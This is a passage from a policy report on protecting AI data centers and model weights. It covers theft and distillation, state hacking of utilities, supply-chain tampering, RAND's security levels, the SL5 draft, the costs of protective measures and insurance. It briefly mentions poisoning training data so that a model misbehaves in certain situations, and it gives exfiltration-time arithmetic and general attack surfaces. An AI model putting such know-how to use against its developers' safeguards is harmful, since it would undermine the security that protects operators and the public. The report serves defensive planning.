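The systems that manage the computers are another attractive target. Most servers contain a small separate processor that lets administrators restart or update them remotely. Guo and Tomlinson warn that this processor works independently of the operating system, so an intruder who controls it can bypass many ordinary defenses. FAI adds that a break-in to the management network could spread across a whole cluster. Security staff may struggle to spot the intrusion because the chips exchange too much data for the usual monitoring tools to inspect.

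The size of the weights helps the defender only if the connection out of the building is slow. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes at ten gigabits per second, but would need about 185 days at one megabit per second, which would give the owner much longer to notice.

An attacker with only a customer account can imitate a model without breaking in. In a distillation attack, they send the model large numbers of questions and use the answers to train another model, which is not an exact copy and may be less capable. The company can look for suspicious patterns of questions equally well wherever the data center is.

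### Volt Typhoon and the controls for power and cooling

An attacker who wants to shut down a campus can target the computers that run its pumps, chillers and electrical equipment, or those of the utilities that supply it. The best-documented preparation for this kind of attack is Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that US agencies attribute to the Chinese government.

In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported with high confidence that the hackers had kept access to the networks of some American communications, energy, transportation and water organizations for at least five years. The hackers wanted to be able to disrupt these networks in a conflict over Taiwan. The American Security Project reports that the FBI identified about 200 compromised organizations. One was a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, that distributes electricity and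 treats drinking water. The hackers were inside its systems for ten months.

Volt Typhoon's intrusions show that a foreign state can prepare an attack years in advance through a utility too small to have much of a security team. A base that buys power or water from such a utility has the same weakness as its private neighbors. Volt Typhoon is known for gaining access rather than for causing blackouts, and there is no public evidence that it entered an AI data center's cooling controls.

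The American Security Project cites two cases in which other hackers went further than gaining access. In November 2023, an Iranian group took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff had to run the system by hand. In 2024, hackers linked to Ukraine's security service claimed to have virtually destroyed a data center that the Russian military used.

A data center's building-control systems can also be exposed to attack. Grant Geyer, an executive at the security company Claroty, writes in CyberScoop's *Why data centers now belong on the critical infrastructure list* that they are often reachable from the internet and poorly configured. Outside contractors connect remotely to maintain equipment, and each connection gives attackers a possible way in. Claroty sells protection for such systems, but Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official now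 at the consultancy FTI, raised a similar concern, telling Bloomberg Government that an attacker who compromised this equipment could essentially shut down all the computers.

Chips normally slow down or switch off when they overheat, so the most likely result of a cooling failure is an outage, though the American Security Project warns that it can also destroy hardware. Owners can reduce the risk by separating the control network from the office network and letting contractors connect only when they have work to do. A large campus would also need staff who could run its cooling by hand, which would be much harder than running a small waterworks by hand.

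Hackers could also use a campus to attack the grid. By switching computing jobs on and off, they could make one site's demand jump or fall by more than 100 megawatts, according to the American Security Project.

### Compromised equipment and software

A data center on a base gets its equipment from the same factories as any other. The American Security Project lists circuit boards, optical transceivers and liquid-cooling parts among the components that US companies buy from China. IAPS calls this dependence a persistent weakness and wants governments to map it and shift production to more trusted places. The Chinese government could demand that manufacturers in China tamper with parts, though the fact that a part was made there does not prove that anyone has tampered with it.

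Tampering with firmware is especially hard to undo because the malicious code can survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing a disk. Buyers also have limited power to demand better security. FAI notes that only a few companies make the most important AI hardware, so a customer unhappy with one supplier's security may not be able to switch to another.

Attackers can also work through software suppliers. In December 2022, attackers planted a malicious package among the components of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. They can also insert examples into training data that teach a model to misbehave in certain situations.

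Inspection catches some of these problems. Technicians can look for counterfeit parts, open a sample of machines and check that firmware matches the version the manufacturer approved. They are less likely to find a flaw that the manufacturer built in, but buying from several suppliers can limit the harm from one. For example, an owner can encrypt a link between sites twice, using devices from two different companies, so that a spy who has compromised one company still cannot read the data.

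### RAND's five security levels

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* for RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government. They proposed five security levels, based on the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive was a coauthor, published a summary under the same title that counts 38 kinds of attack in the report.

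| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One expert, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 experts, one year, up to $10 million |
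| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The security levels cover theft but not physical attack, and AI may make them harder to apply. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources, so ten people might eventually do what once took a hundred.

When RAND proposed the scale, it thought SL5 protection was "currently not possible" and would need help from national security agencies, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 post by Anthropic.

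### Progress toward SL5

Nevo's 2025 proposal called for a national effort to reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, has since done much of the design work. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. About 100 people, including engineers from AI companies and government security specialists, work on the technical side.

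The task force published its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It would protect model weights in "enclaves", groups of computers that run only approved code and have a physical limit on how much data can leave. The draft is a plan rather than evidence that anyone has reached SL5, and it leaves important questions open, including whether companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

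The design also depends on chips that do not yet exist. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can isolate the data in their memory, but they rely on the server's main processor to do so, and commercial designs are generally not meant to stop physical attacks on the chip. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a sealed hardware module that would store the model's weights, do all the computing, and release only the results. If it worked, a company could worry less about who had access to the building. But chipmakers take years to develop new security features.

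Even an SL5 data center would do little to protect research ideas that people discuss in ordinary offices. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such ideas and proposes a separate set of five levels for protecting them.

### What developers claim and what outsiders think

Anthropic has published one of the more detailed accounts of its own security. In May 2025, it adopted a standard called ASL-3, which *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes as suitable against sophisticated nonstate attackers. The standard is close to RAND's SL3, except that it excludes sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state. Anthropic (2026) records that the company widened this exclusion days before adopting the standard. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

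*AI companies aren't planning to secure*, an outside critique, calls that exception dubious. It argues that many outsiders can hack an employee's account, so a company vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. The critique also assumes that Anthropic made the change because it could not meet the old standard, though it offers no direct evidence.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for any developer whose models could replace scarce experts in creating new biological weapons or greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level by itself. Its reasoning, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that it could fall behind if it accepted burdensome restrictions and its competitors did not. It has instead set public goals, including broadly strengthening its internal systems by July 2027,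 and is funding experimental research on stopping the strongest attackers.

Even SL4 may be too low for the most valuable models. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about AI safety, argues that states would go beyond their routine operations to steal a model able to speed up AI research.

Other developers have promised less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some commit to protecting weights against cybercrime groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, treats recent cybersecurity blunders at Anthropic as evidence of weak basic security. These are outside judgments, and no developer appears to have published an independent audit that rates its security on RAND's scale.

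### Which protections need a special site

The table divides the main measures in the SL5 draft by whether they depend on the building.

| Measure | What it involves | Needs a special site? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | No link to outside networks; each enclave inside one facility | Yes |
| Shielded rooms | Unbroken walls, floor and ceiling; no wireless devices; barriers against stray radio signals | Yes |
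| Controlled entry | Double-door vestibules, two vetted people always present, fast response to alarms | Yes |
| Hardware inspection | Checks for tampered or counterfeit parts | Partly; needs a secure receiving area |
| Approved software | Computers refuse any code that reviewers have not tested and signed | No |
| Two-person approval | Nobody can copy or move weights alone | No |
| Chip security | Chips encrypt data and prove that they are genuine | No |
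| Vetting and monitoring | Stricter checks for people with more access | No |

Shielding is necessary because computers give off faint radio signals, and their power use varies with the work they do. A spy with the right equipment could use either to learn what a machine is processing. The builder has to enclose the whole room in continuous shielding and protect every opening for pipes, cables and air. That is practical in a new building but very disruptive in one already full of running chips.

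Much of the rest can start now on any site, because most of the ASL-3 controls that Anthropic has described do not depend on the building. They include temporary access to weights, research tools that never expose the weights, and fake copies that set off an alarm when someone opens them.

### The case for purpose-built government facilities

A new government site could include all the measures in the table from the start. Planners could choose a location surrounded by empty land, which would keep eavesdroppers at a distance and leave room for several layers of fencing and checkpoints. The SL5 draft relies on a US intelligence standard that calls for guards to respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is left outside locked containers. A base with its own armed force could meet that response time more easily than a remote private campus that relies on the county sheriff.

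The government can also provide help that companies cannot buy, such as security clearances, classified warnings about foreign spies, and specialists who already build shielded rooms for intelligence agencies. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a company may need such help to defeat the attackers they consider. If companies shared a few sites, none would have to develop this expertise alone, but a site holding several companies' models would also be a more valuable target.

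The closest offer so far is the November 2026 round, in which the Army's first choice is an isolated campus built to the same intelligence standard. But the Army wants those campuses for Top Secret work and has not offered them for protecting commercial models from theft.

Federal ownership helps here but is not essential. The SL5 draft allows a company's secure network to include private offices, even in San Francisco, if they meet the same building and entry rules. A company could also build an SL5 data center on its own land and ask the government only for clearances and advice.

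### What isolation costs

The main objection to these facilities is that a company makes money by connecting its models to customers. A data center that wrote a million words a second for its users, at six bytes per word, would send out two terabytes in less than four days. A limit on outgoing data loose enough to allow those answers through would also let a thief take an entire two-terabyte model within a week, if the theft could be disguised as ordinary traffic.

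Research would also slow. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, so researchers must wait for someone to test and approve any change to a program that uses the weights. Large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites training a model together might exchange results this way once a day, whereas chips in an ordinary training run do so every few seconds. They acknowledge that training across sites may be impossible under their rules.

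They try to limit the damage by allowing faster work elsewhere on the isolated network, where AI models could run experiments in closed-off environments without direct access to the weights. Their main intended user is a company close to automating AI research, which would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Such a company would lose less revenue by cutting off outside customers.

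A company could keep an unreleased model in an isolated facility and serve its older models from ordinary data centers. Once the company released the model, however, thieves could try to steal copies from the less secure network. Holding models back would also cost the company revenue if a competitor kept releasing its best models and winning customers.

### Official standards as of December 2026

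The government has not finished a security standard for AI data centers. The AI Action Plan called for one in July 2025, mainly for military and intelligence work. In February 2026, FAI found that the most common security standards were designed for other kinds of computing. It suggested starting from NIST's catalog of protections and adding rules for AI equipment. Thiergart and colleagues built the SL5 draft this way a month later.

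NIST published its own draft on July 27, 2026. One of its two authors, Bennett Tomlinson, had also written the FAI analysis. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the draft as carrying out the AI Action Plan's request. As a first step, Guo and Tomlinson analyze threats to the computers and make basic recommendations, leaving the site, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to separate work. The comment period closed on September 25, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version.

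Congress has concentrated on systems the military uses. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop cyber and physical security requirements for AI it buys and apply them to its contractors. These requirements would not automatically cover a company that only rents land from the Air Force. The act also requires a study, due in December 2026, of how to deter cyberattacks on defense data systems and the infrastructure that supports them. The Pentagon does not appear to have published either the requirements or the study.

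AI data centers have no critical infrastructure sector of their own. They fall under several of the 16 existing sectors, so different agencies and rules may apply to different sites. New America, a think tank, finds that policy has mostly treated them as ordinary data centers, without separate cybersecurity requirements. The American Security Project wants to make them a 17th sector, with CISA in charge and minimum standards based on how sensitive each site's work is.

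A designation would give one agency clear responsibility, but that agency would still need staff and money. CISA had begun studying how a data center failure could spread to services such as health care, but Bloomberg Government reported in April that a partial government shutdown had halted the work. At that time, the administration had shown no sign of wanting new security rules for data centers.

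Without waiting for Congress, the government could use its leases as a landowner to require new tenants to meet a particular security level. Biden's order would have done this in more general terms. The requirement would not cover the much larger number of campuses on private land. Without a finished federal standard, officials would also have to write their own requirements or borrow from a draft.

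## What protection costs and who pays

Most protective measures cost little compared with the campus they protect. A one-gigawatt AI data center campus costs about $41 billion, and guards, a counter-drone system, a reinforced shell or a Patriot battery would each add about 2 percent or less to that cost. Deep burial and strict network isolation are the most expensive measures because the delays and lost sales they cause can cost far more than concrete or weapons.

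Whether a protective measure is worth its price depends on the chance of an attack, which nobody has reliably estimated. Companies currently pay for most protection. Taxpayers would pay more if soldiers or missile batteries defended the campuses, and rent from federal land would probably not cover the added cost.

### What a one-gigawatt campus costs

The average data center cost $10.7 million per megawatt to build in 2025, according to real estate firm JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook*. At that price, a one-gigawatt campus would cost $10.7 billion before its owner bought any chips. JLL forecasts $11.3 million per megawatt for 2026, and says AI computers and other technical equipment can add as much as $25 million per megawatt. Construction costs vary by location, from $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt in the United States and Canada, excluding AI chips, according to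 CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*.

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates the total cost of an AI data center at about $41 billion per gigawatt. Its detailed figures are for a 200-megawatt campus: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computers. Scaled up to a gigawatt, that is $13 billion for the building and power infrastructure and $28 billion for the computers.

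Newer chips may raise the total. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Bank of America gives the highest recent range, reported in ServerNews' *Мировые затраты на строительство ЦОД уже в этом году достигнут $1 трлн* (2026) ("Global spending on data center construction will reach $1 trillion this year"). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives an earlier estimate.

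| Estimate, per gigawatt | Building and power | Chips and other computing equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| JLL, 2026 forecast | $11.3 billion | Up to $25 billion | Up to $36 billion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September 2026 | $13 billion | $28 billion | $41 billion |
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | $14 billion | $30 billion | $44 billion |
| Foxconn, 2026 | Not separated | Not separated | Up to $47 billion |
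| Bank of America, October 2026 | Not separated | Not separated | $49–57 billion |

The estimates do not all define a gigawatt the same way. Epoch AI counts only the power used by the servers, while Van Nieuwerburgh counts the power used by the whole site, including cooling. In the estimates that list computers separately, the computers cost about twice as much as everything else.

Owning and running such a campus costs about $8.5 billion a year, according to a separate model by Epoch AI. The breakdown, reproduced by the Chinese financial site JRJ, is $7.6 billion for the yearly cost of capital and $0.9 billion for operations, including $594 million for electricity and $40 million for staff.

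### Six measures for one campus

The table gives the costs of six protective measures for a $41 billion campus. Figures marked "sourced" come from published prices. The rest are rough estimates, and the real costs could easily be half or double.

The yearly total is the running costs plus 13 percent of the purchase cost. Epoch AI uses 13 percent to spread the cost of a data center building, including financing, over the building's life.

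| Measure | Purchase cost | Running cost per year | Total per year | Added building time | Purchase as share of campus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, fences and cameras | $50–100 million | $15 million | $20–30 million | None | 0.1–0.2% |
| Counter-drone system | $20–50 million | $5–15 million | $10–20 million | None | About 0.1% |
| Reinforced shell | $0.5–0.9 billion | Under $10 million | $65–130 million | 0–6 months | 1–2% |
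| Patriot battery | $450 million (sourced) | $30 million or more | $90 million or more | None, but a long wait for the battery | 1% |
| Deep burial | $1–5 billion | $20–100 million | $150–750 million | 2–5 years | 2–12% |
| Strict network isolation | $0.3–1 billion | $60–200 million, plus lost sales | $100–330 million, plus lost sales | 6–12 months | 1–2% |

The guard estimate assumes 20 posts staffed around the clock. That requires 100 guards, who cost about $12 million a year at $120,000 each, including benefits and supervision. A smaller campus would not save much, because the minimum staffing for round-the-clock jobs doesn't shrink in proportion to a site's power capacity, according to the consultancy KPMG.

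The estimate for defending against drones covers sensors, jammers, about 100 interceptors and a crew of four on every shift. It assumes that someone at the site has legal authority to use the equipment.

CRE Daily reports that the building structure and groundwork make up 17 percent of construction costs, or about $1.9 billion of an $11 billion building. Making the structure strong enough to resist attack drones might add a quarter to a half to that cost. Concrete shelters for ten main transformers would add less than $30 million at Ukrainian prices.

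The Patriot price is based on the Congressional Research Service's estimate for a battalion. The Patriot's running cost is based on the Congressional Budget Office's figure for a THAAD battery, so the true amount may differ. The burial estimate includes only the digging, at up to five times the price of Singapore's oil caverns, plus 2 percent a year for pumps, ventilation and upkeep.

The cost of isolation is the least certain estimate in the table. It is based on the assumptions that shielding 100,000 square meters of computer halls costs $3,000 to $10,000 per square meter and that the site needs 300 to 1,000 more vetted staff at $200,000 each.

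#### Delay can cost more than construction

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the revenue from a gigawatt of data center capacity at $40 billion a year. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that this matches short-term rental prices, and that contracts of five years or longer pay between a quarter and just under half as much. A one-gigawatt campus on long contracts would bring in about $10 billion to $20 billion a year. Subtracting Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion for annual costs leaves about $1.5 billion to $11.5 billion.

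A six-month delay could therefore postpone $0.75 billion to $5.75 billion in profit, which may be more than the reinforced shell costs. The owner might earn some of it later, but chip prices and rents could fall in the meantime. The delay is worse if the chips have already arrived, because the owner pays for them while they sit idle.

An owner could reinforce a data center's shell without delaying its opening if the campus is waiting for electricity anyway. Zabelin writes in *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) that the shell of a very large data center takes 18 to 24 months to build, while waits for a grid connection can extend the whole project to four to six years. A campus with its own gas turbines would have less time for the extra work.

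### When a measure pays for itself

Suppose an attack would cost the owner L, and the chance of one in any year is p. The expected yearly loss is pL. A measure that cuts the chance of that loss by a fraction r saves prL a year on average. If the measure costs C a year, it pays for itself when p is greater than C/(rL).

For example, a measure that costs $100 million a year and halves the risk of a $40 billion loss breaks even when the annual chance of such an attack is $100 million ÷ (0.5 × $40 billion), or 0.5 percent. It is worth buying if the owner expects an attack that severe more than once every 200 years. A reinforced shell and a Patriot battery each cost roughly $100 million a year.

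| Yearly cost | Reduction in risk | Loss | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50% | $40 billion (whole campus) | 0.5%, or once in 200 years |
| $20 million | 50% | $40 billion | 0.1%, or once in 1,000 years |
| $100 million | 10% | $40 billion | 2.5%, or once in 40 years |
| $100 million | 50% | $5 billion (six-month outage) | 4%, or once in 25 years |
| $4 million (transformer shelters) | 50% | $5 billion | 0.16%, or once in 625 years |
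| $750 million (expensive burial) | 90% | $40 billion | 2.1%, or once in 48 years |

The size of the loss matters as much as the price of the measure. A few small drones could plausibly stop a campus by hitting its transformers or chillers, but they would not destroy $28 billion of computers spread across many buildings. The $5 billion rows, which count six months of revenue at the lower contract price and leave out repairs, are therefore a better guide to that kind of attack. Cheap shelters and spare transformers are much easier to justify against such an outage than a $100 million measure is.

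Actual losses can be smaller still. Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers* reports that the Gulf strikes cost Amazon about $150 million in credits to customers. That figure excludes rebuilding, and a gigawatt of AI chips is worth far more than the computing Amazon lost there. If the credits were the whole loss, a $100 million measure that halved the risk would not pay even if an attack came every year.

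The chance of attack is the hardest number to estimate. Epoch AI was tracking 13 large US data centers in November 2025. Those 13 would have to operate for about 46 years (600 campus-years) without a serious attack to show with 95 percent confidence that the yearly risk to each was below 0.5 percent, and the threat would have changed by then.

Owners also need to estimate the likelihood of the particular attack that a measure protects against. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of a war in which an enemy fires conventional missiles at US infrastructure, and a one-in-ten chance that the enemy would then hit a given campus. The campus's yearly risk is 0.1 percent, a fifth of the risk that would justify a Patriot battery. A counter-drone system that costs $20 million a year and halves the risk of a $5 billion outage would break even if the yearly chance of a drone attack causing that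 outage were 0.8 percent.

#### What the rule leaves out

The cost of the campus is a poor measure of the damage from theft. A thief who copies the model weights leaves the chips running, so the owner loses its lead over competitors, and the country's loss depends on who gets the model. The same formula works if someone can put a value on these losses, but estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred. The risk of theft over a network cannot justify walls or air defenses, which do nothing to prevent it.

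The rule also counts only the owner's loss. If a training run stopped at a critical moment, the country might fall behind a rival by months. Raising the loss from $40 billion to $100 billion to reflect this would lower the break-even chance from 0.5 to 0.2 percent. Such a delay has no market price, so a government could make almost any defense look worthwhile by assuming a large enough loss.

Attackers can also switch targets. If a strong fence at one campus only sends them to the next, it benefits the owner without making the country safer. Attackers may also keep the same target and change methods, as Russia did when it began hitting the equipment around Ukraine's sheltered transformers. In that case r is smaller than the owner expected.

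The savings from protective measures also overlap. If a reinforced shell halves the risk, a second measure that halves the remaining risk saves only half as much money as it would alone, so an attack must be twice as likely for that measure to pay for itself. An owner who evaluated each measure separately could buy too many.

### Spending the money on a second site

The same $100 million a year could pay for about 12 megawatts of spare computing elsewhere, at Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 million per megawatt. That is only 1.2 percent of the campus's capacity, but it could keep a small, essential service running. Leaving that capacity idle would also give up $120 million to $240 million a year in possible revenue at long-contract prices.

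The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* favors much more redundancy. It explains that a fully fault-tolerant design duplicates everything, including the AI hardware. An idle duplicate of a one-gigawatt campus would cost $8.5 billion a year. Even if the duplicate prevented the entire $40 billion loss, it would be worth its cost only if the chance of that loss was above 21 percent a year.

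Sharing the reserve makes it cheaper. Ten one-gigawatt campuses could each keep 100 megawatts free, enough together to replace most of one lost campus. Each owner would pay about $850 million a year, which is still far more than most of the measures in the table cost. Companies are more likely to run all their chips and, after an attack, switch off less important work. This costs almost nothing beforehand, but it requires agreements about whose work stops first.

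Another option is to build spare halls with power but no chips. At $13 million per megawatt for the structure and power, $100 million a year would pay for about 59 megawatts of these halls, excluding running costs. If an attack destroyed the cooling plant but spared the computers, crews could move some computers into the spare halls, which would have room for only a small share of those on a gigawatt campus.

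Unlike a wall or weapon, spare capacity works regardless of what caused the outage. The American Security Project reports that 79 percent of 97 data center markets face flooding, extreme wind, wildfire or similar hazards. An owner can include those risks in the break-even calculation for a second site, but not for a counter-drone system. Copies of the model weights are the cheapest form of redundancy because they need only a few terabytes of storage.

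### The $2 billion estimate for national defenses

The American Security Project says the country needs at least $2 billion in additional cyber and physical defenses for AI data centers by 2030. This is one of the few public national estimates, but the evidence for it is very weak. Its only source is Encor Advisors' *How Much Does a Data Center Cost?*, a general guide from a broker that advises Canadian companies renting data center space.

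The guide lists security among the costs of a data center and describes it as a substantial commitment. As of mid-June 2026, it gave no price for security measures and no total for the United States. The American Security Project does not explain how it derived the $2 billion figure from the guide, which measures the money would buy, or who would provide it.

The $2 billion figure also looks small. Van Nieuwerburgh expects US builders to complete 183 gigawatts of data centers by 2032. Even if only a third of that capacity opened by 2030, $2 billion would come to about $33 million per gigawatt. That might pay for a counter-drone system or a little over two years of guards, but not a reinforced shell. Duke Energy alone planned to spend $535 million on substation security in six states.

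The $2 billion would buy more protection per site if it were spent on only a few sites. Divided among the 13 campuses that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, it would provide about $154 million each, enough for fences, a counter-drone system and transformer shelters. The full $2 billion would buy only four Patriot batteries, so it is best read as a call for more spending, not as a budget.

### What companies and their customers pay

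Even on federal land, the tenant pays for most protection at its campus unless the lease provides otherwise. But the tenant may not own everything on the site. Van Nieuwerburgh describes projects in which a developer owns the building, a technology company rents it and fills it with chips, and investors or lenders supply much of the money. Debt often covers 70 to 80 percent of the cost of the buildings and power infrastructure.

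This can leave a campus with too little protection. For a developer that owns only the $13 billion of building and power equipment, the $100 million measure is justified only if the yearly chance of attack is at least 1.5 percent, three times the threshold for the whole campus. The technology company has more to lose but may not control the construction. The two could share the cost through the lease, and lenders could require protection as a condition of the loan.

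Customers would probably pay part of the bill through higher prices. A cost of $100 million is 0.5 to 1 percent of a campus's $10 billion to $20 billion in yearly revenue. A company might still hesitate to pay for protection if its competitors did not, since customers cannot easily tell which campus would survive an attack. A rule covering every large campus would remove this competitive disadvantage.

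### What insurance covers

S&P Global Ratings projects that insurance premiums for data center construction and operation could reach $10 billion in 2026 (cited in Wilde 2026, *Data Center Insurance Boom May Obscure Claims' Difficulty*). A single project might eventually need $30 billion in coverage.

Most commercial property policies exclude damage from hostile or warlike action by a government (Hart Energy, 2026). Owners can sometimes contest the exclusion, for instance if the building is in a country that is not a party to the war. That argument would be of little use to a US campus in a war between the United States and Russia.

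Owners can buy separate political violence or war-on-land insurance that covers attacks on property, according to S&P Global. But insurers cut back sharply after the Gulf strikes. Semafor's *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* reports that a data center developer in the region could previously buy up to $3 billion of war coverage for one property, and that an executive at the insurance broker Aon put the new maximum at about $100 million. That would cover about a quarter of one percent of a $41 billion campus. Terms in the United States could be better because the risk is lower.

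Covert attacks would be harder to classify under insurance policies that exclude war. After Russia's NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drugmaker Merck claimed $1.4 billion, and its insurers cited the war exclusion. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the remaining insurers later settled. Many insurers have since written stricter exclusions for cyberattacks by governments.

Coverage is also uncertain if an attack hits only the campus's suppliers. McGuireWoods' *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* warns that whether the policy pays may depend on how it defines the property a data center relies on and how directly the supplier must serve the campus. An owner whose power comes through a distant substation should check these terms before an attack.

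Terrorism is easier to insure in the United States. After September 11, 2001, Congress required commercial insurers to offer terrorism coverage. If the Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism and the losses are very large, the government pays 80 percent of an insurer's losses above a deductible. Congress last renewed the program in 2019, and it runs through 2027. Taxpayers therefore already carry some of the risk of a major terrorist attack on a data center, wherever it is in the country.

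The attacking country is unlikely to pay for the damage. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, cites a 1923 arbitration over telegraph cables that US forces cut during the Spanish-American War. The British company that owned the cables received no compensation because the tribunal considered cutting them a legitimate act of war. Abuwasel also warns that courts in the Gulf may make cloud providers refund customers, since a company that signs a contract during a regional war can foresee disruption. US courts may decide differently, so a provider and its customers should settle in their contract who bears the loss.

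A company that received a $28 billion insurance payout for destroyed chips could still wait a long time for new ones. Insurers could, however, encourage hardening by charging lower premiums for campuses with sheltered transformers and trained guards, as they do for buildings with sprinklers.

### Rent, subsidies and the public interest

Rent on federal land is too low to pay for much military protection. In Epoch AI's model, as broken down by JRJ, land for a one-gigawatt campus costs about $13 million a year. At that rent, the government would need about 35 years to recover the price of one Patriot battery, and the rent would not cover the battery's running costs. CRE Daily reports that land makes up 7 percent of construction costs, which implies a land value several times higher than in Epoch AI's model, although remote federal land may be cheaper than the sites in that average.

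The law that authorizes enhanced use leases reserves at least half of the cash proceeds for the base that leased out the land, but commanders may want to spend that money on building repairs or utility bills rather than on guards. If the tenant pays rent in kind, there may be little cash to spend on guards.

Critics therefore see public defense of these campuses as a gift to companies that can afford to protect themselves. Christabel Randolph, who opposes the bill to let private owners disable drones, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that a handful of companies, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, own the largest AI data centers in the country. The commentator Tucker Carlson argued that if investors fear attacks by ordinary Americans, the projects may not be good for Americans. Only 33 percent of adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported rapid development of AI data centers.

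The companies could afford most of the measures in the table. Van Nieuwerburgh expects five of the largest technology companies to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, and a Patriot battery would cost about 0.06 percent of that. Their investment is due to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time, so they have less spare cash than their size suggests, but spending $100 million a year per campus would not reduce it much.

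Supporters reply that protection benefits far more people than the owners. Representative Matt Van Epps, defending the drone bill, said an attack on a substation or water plant could disrupt vital services and endanger many people. The American Security Project makes a similar case for AI, counting more than 440 government uses in which AI is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's lives or national security. A company deciding how much to spend on guards has little reason to consider harm to people who are not its customers.

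This is a good reason for the government to make sure important campuses are protected, but not for taxpayers to pay for all of it. The government requires the owners of commercial nuclear plants to hire armed guards, even though the public benefits. It could likewise require data center owners to pay for guards, shelters and spare transformers, and reserve public money for threats that no company can legally or practically handle, such as missiles.

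A developer that expected the Army to defend its campus for free might also put more chips in one place or choose a riskier site, because the government would bear part of the cost. If the government protected only campuses on federal land, their tenants would have an advantage over competitors on private land whose work might matter just as much to the country.

Charging the companies would reduce the subsidy, but a tenant that paid for a missile battery might object when commanders needed it elsewhere. A lease could deal with this by charging for any protection the military provides while letting commanders withdraw it.
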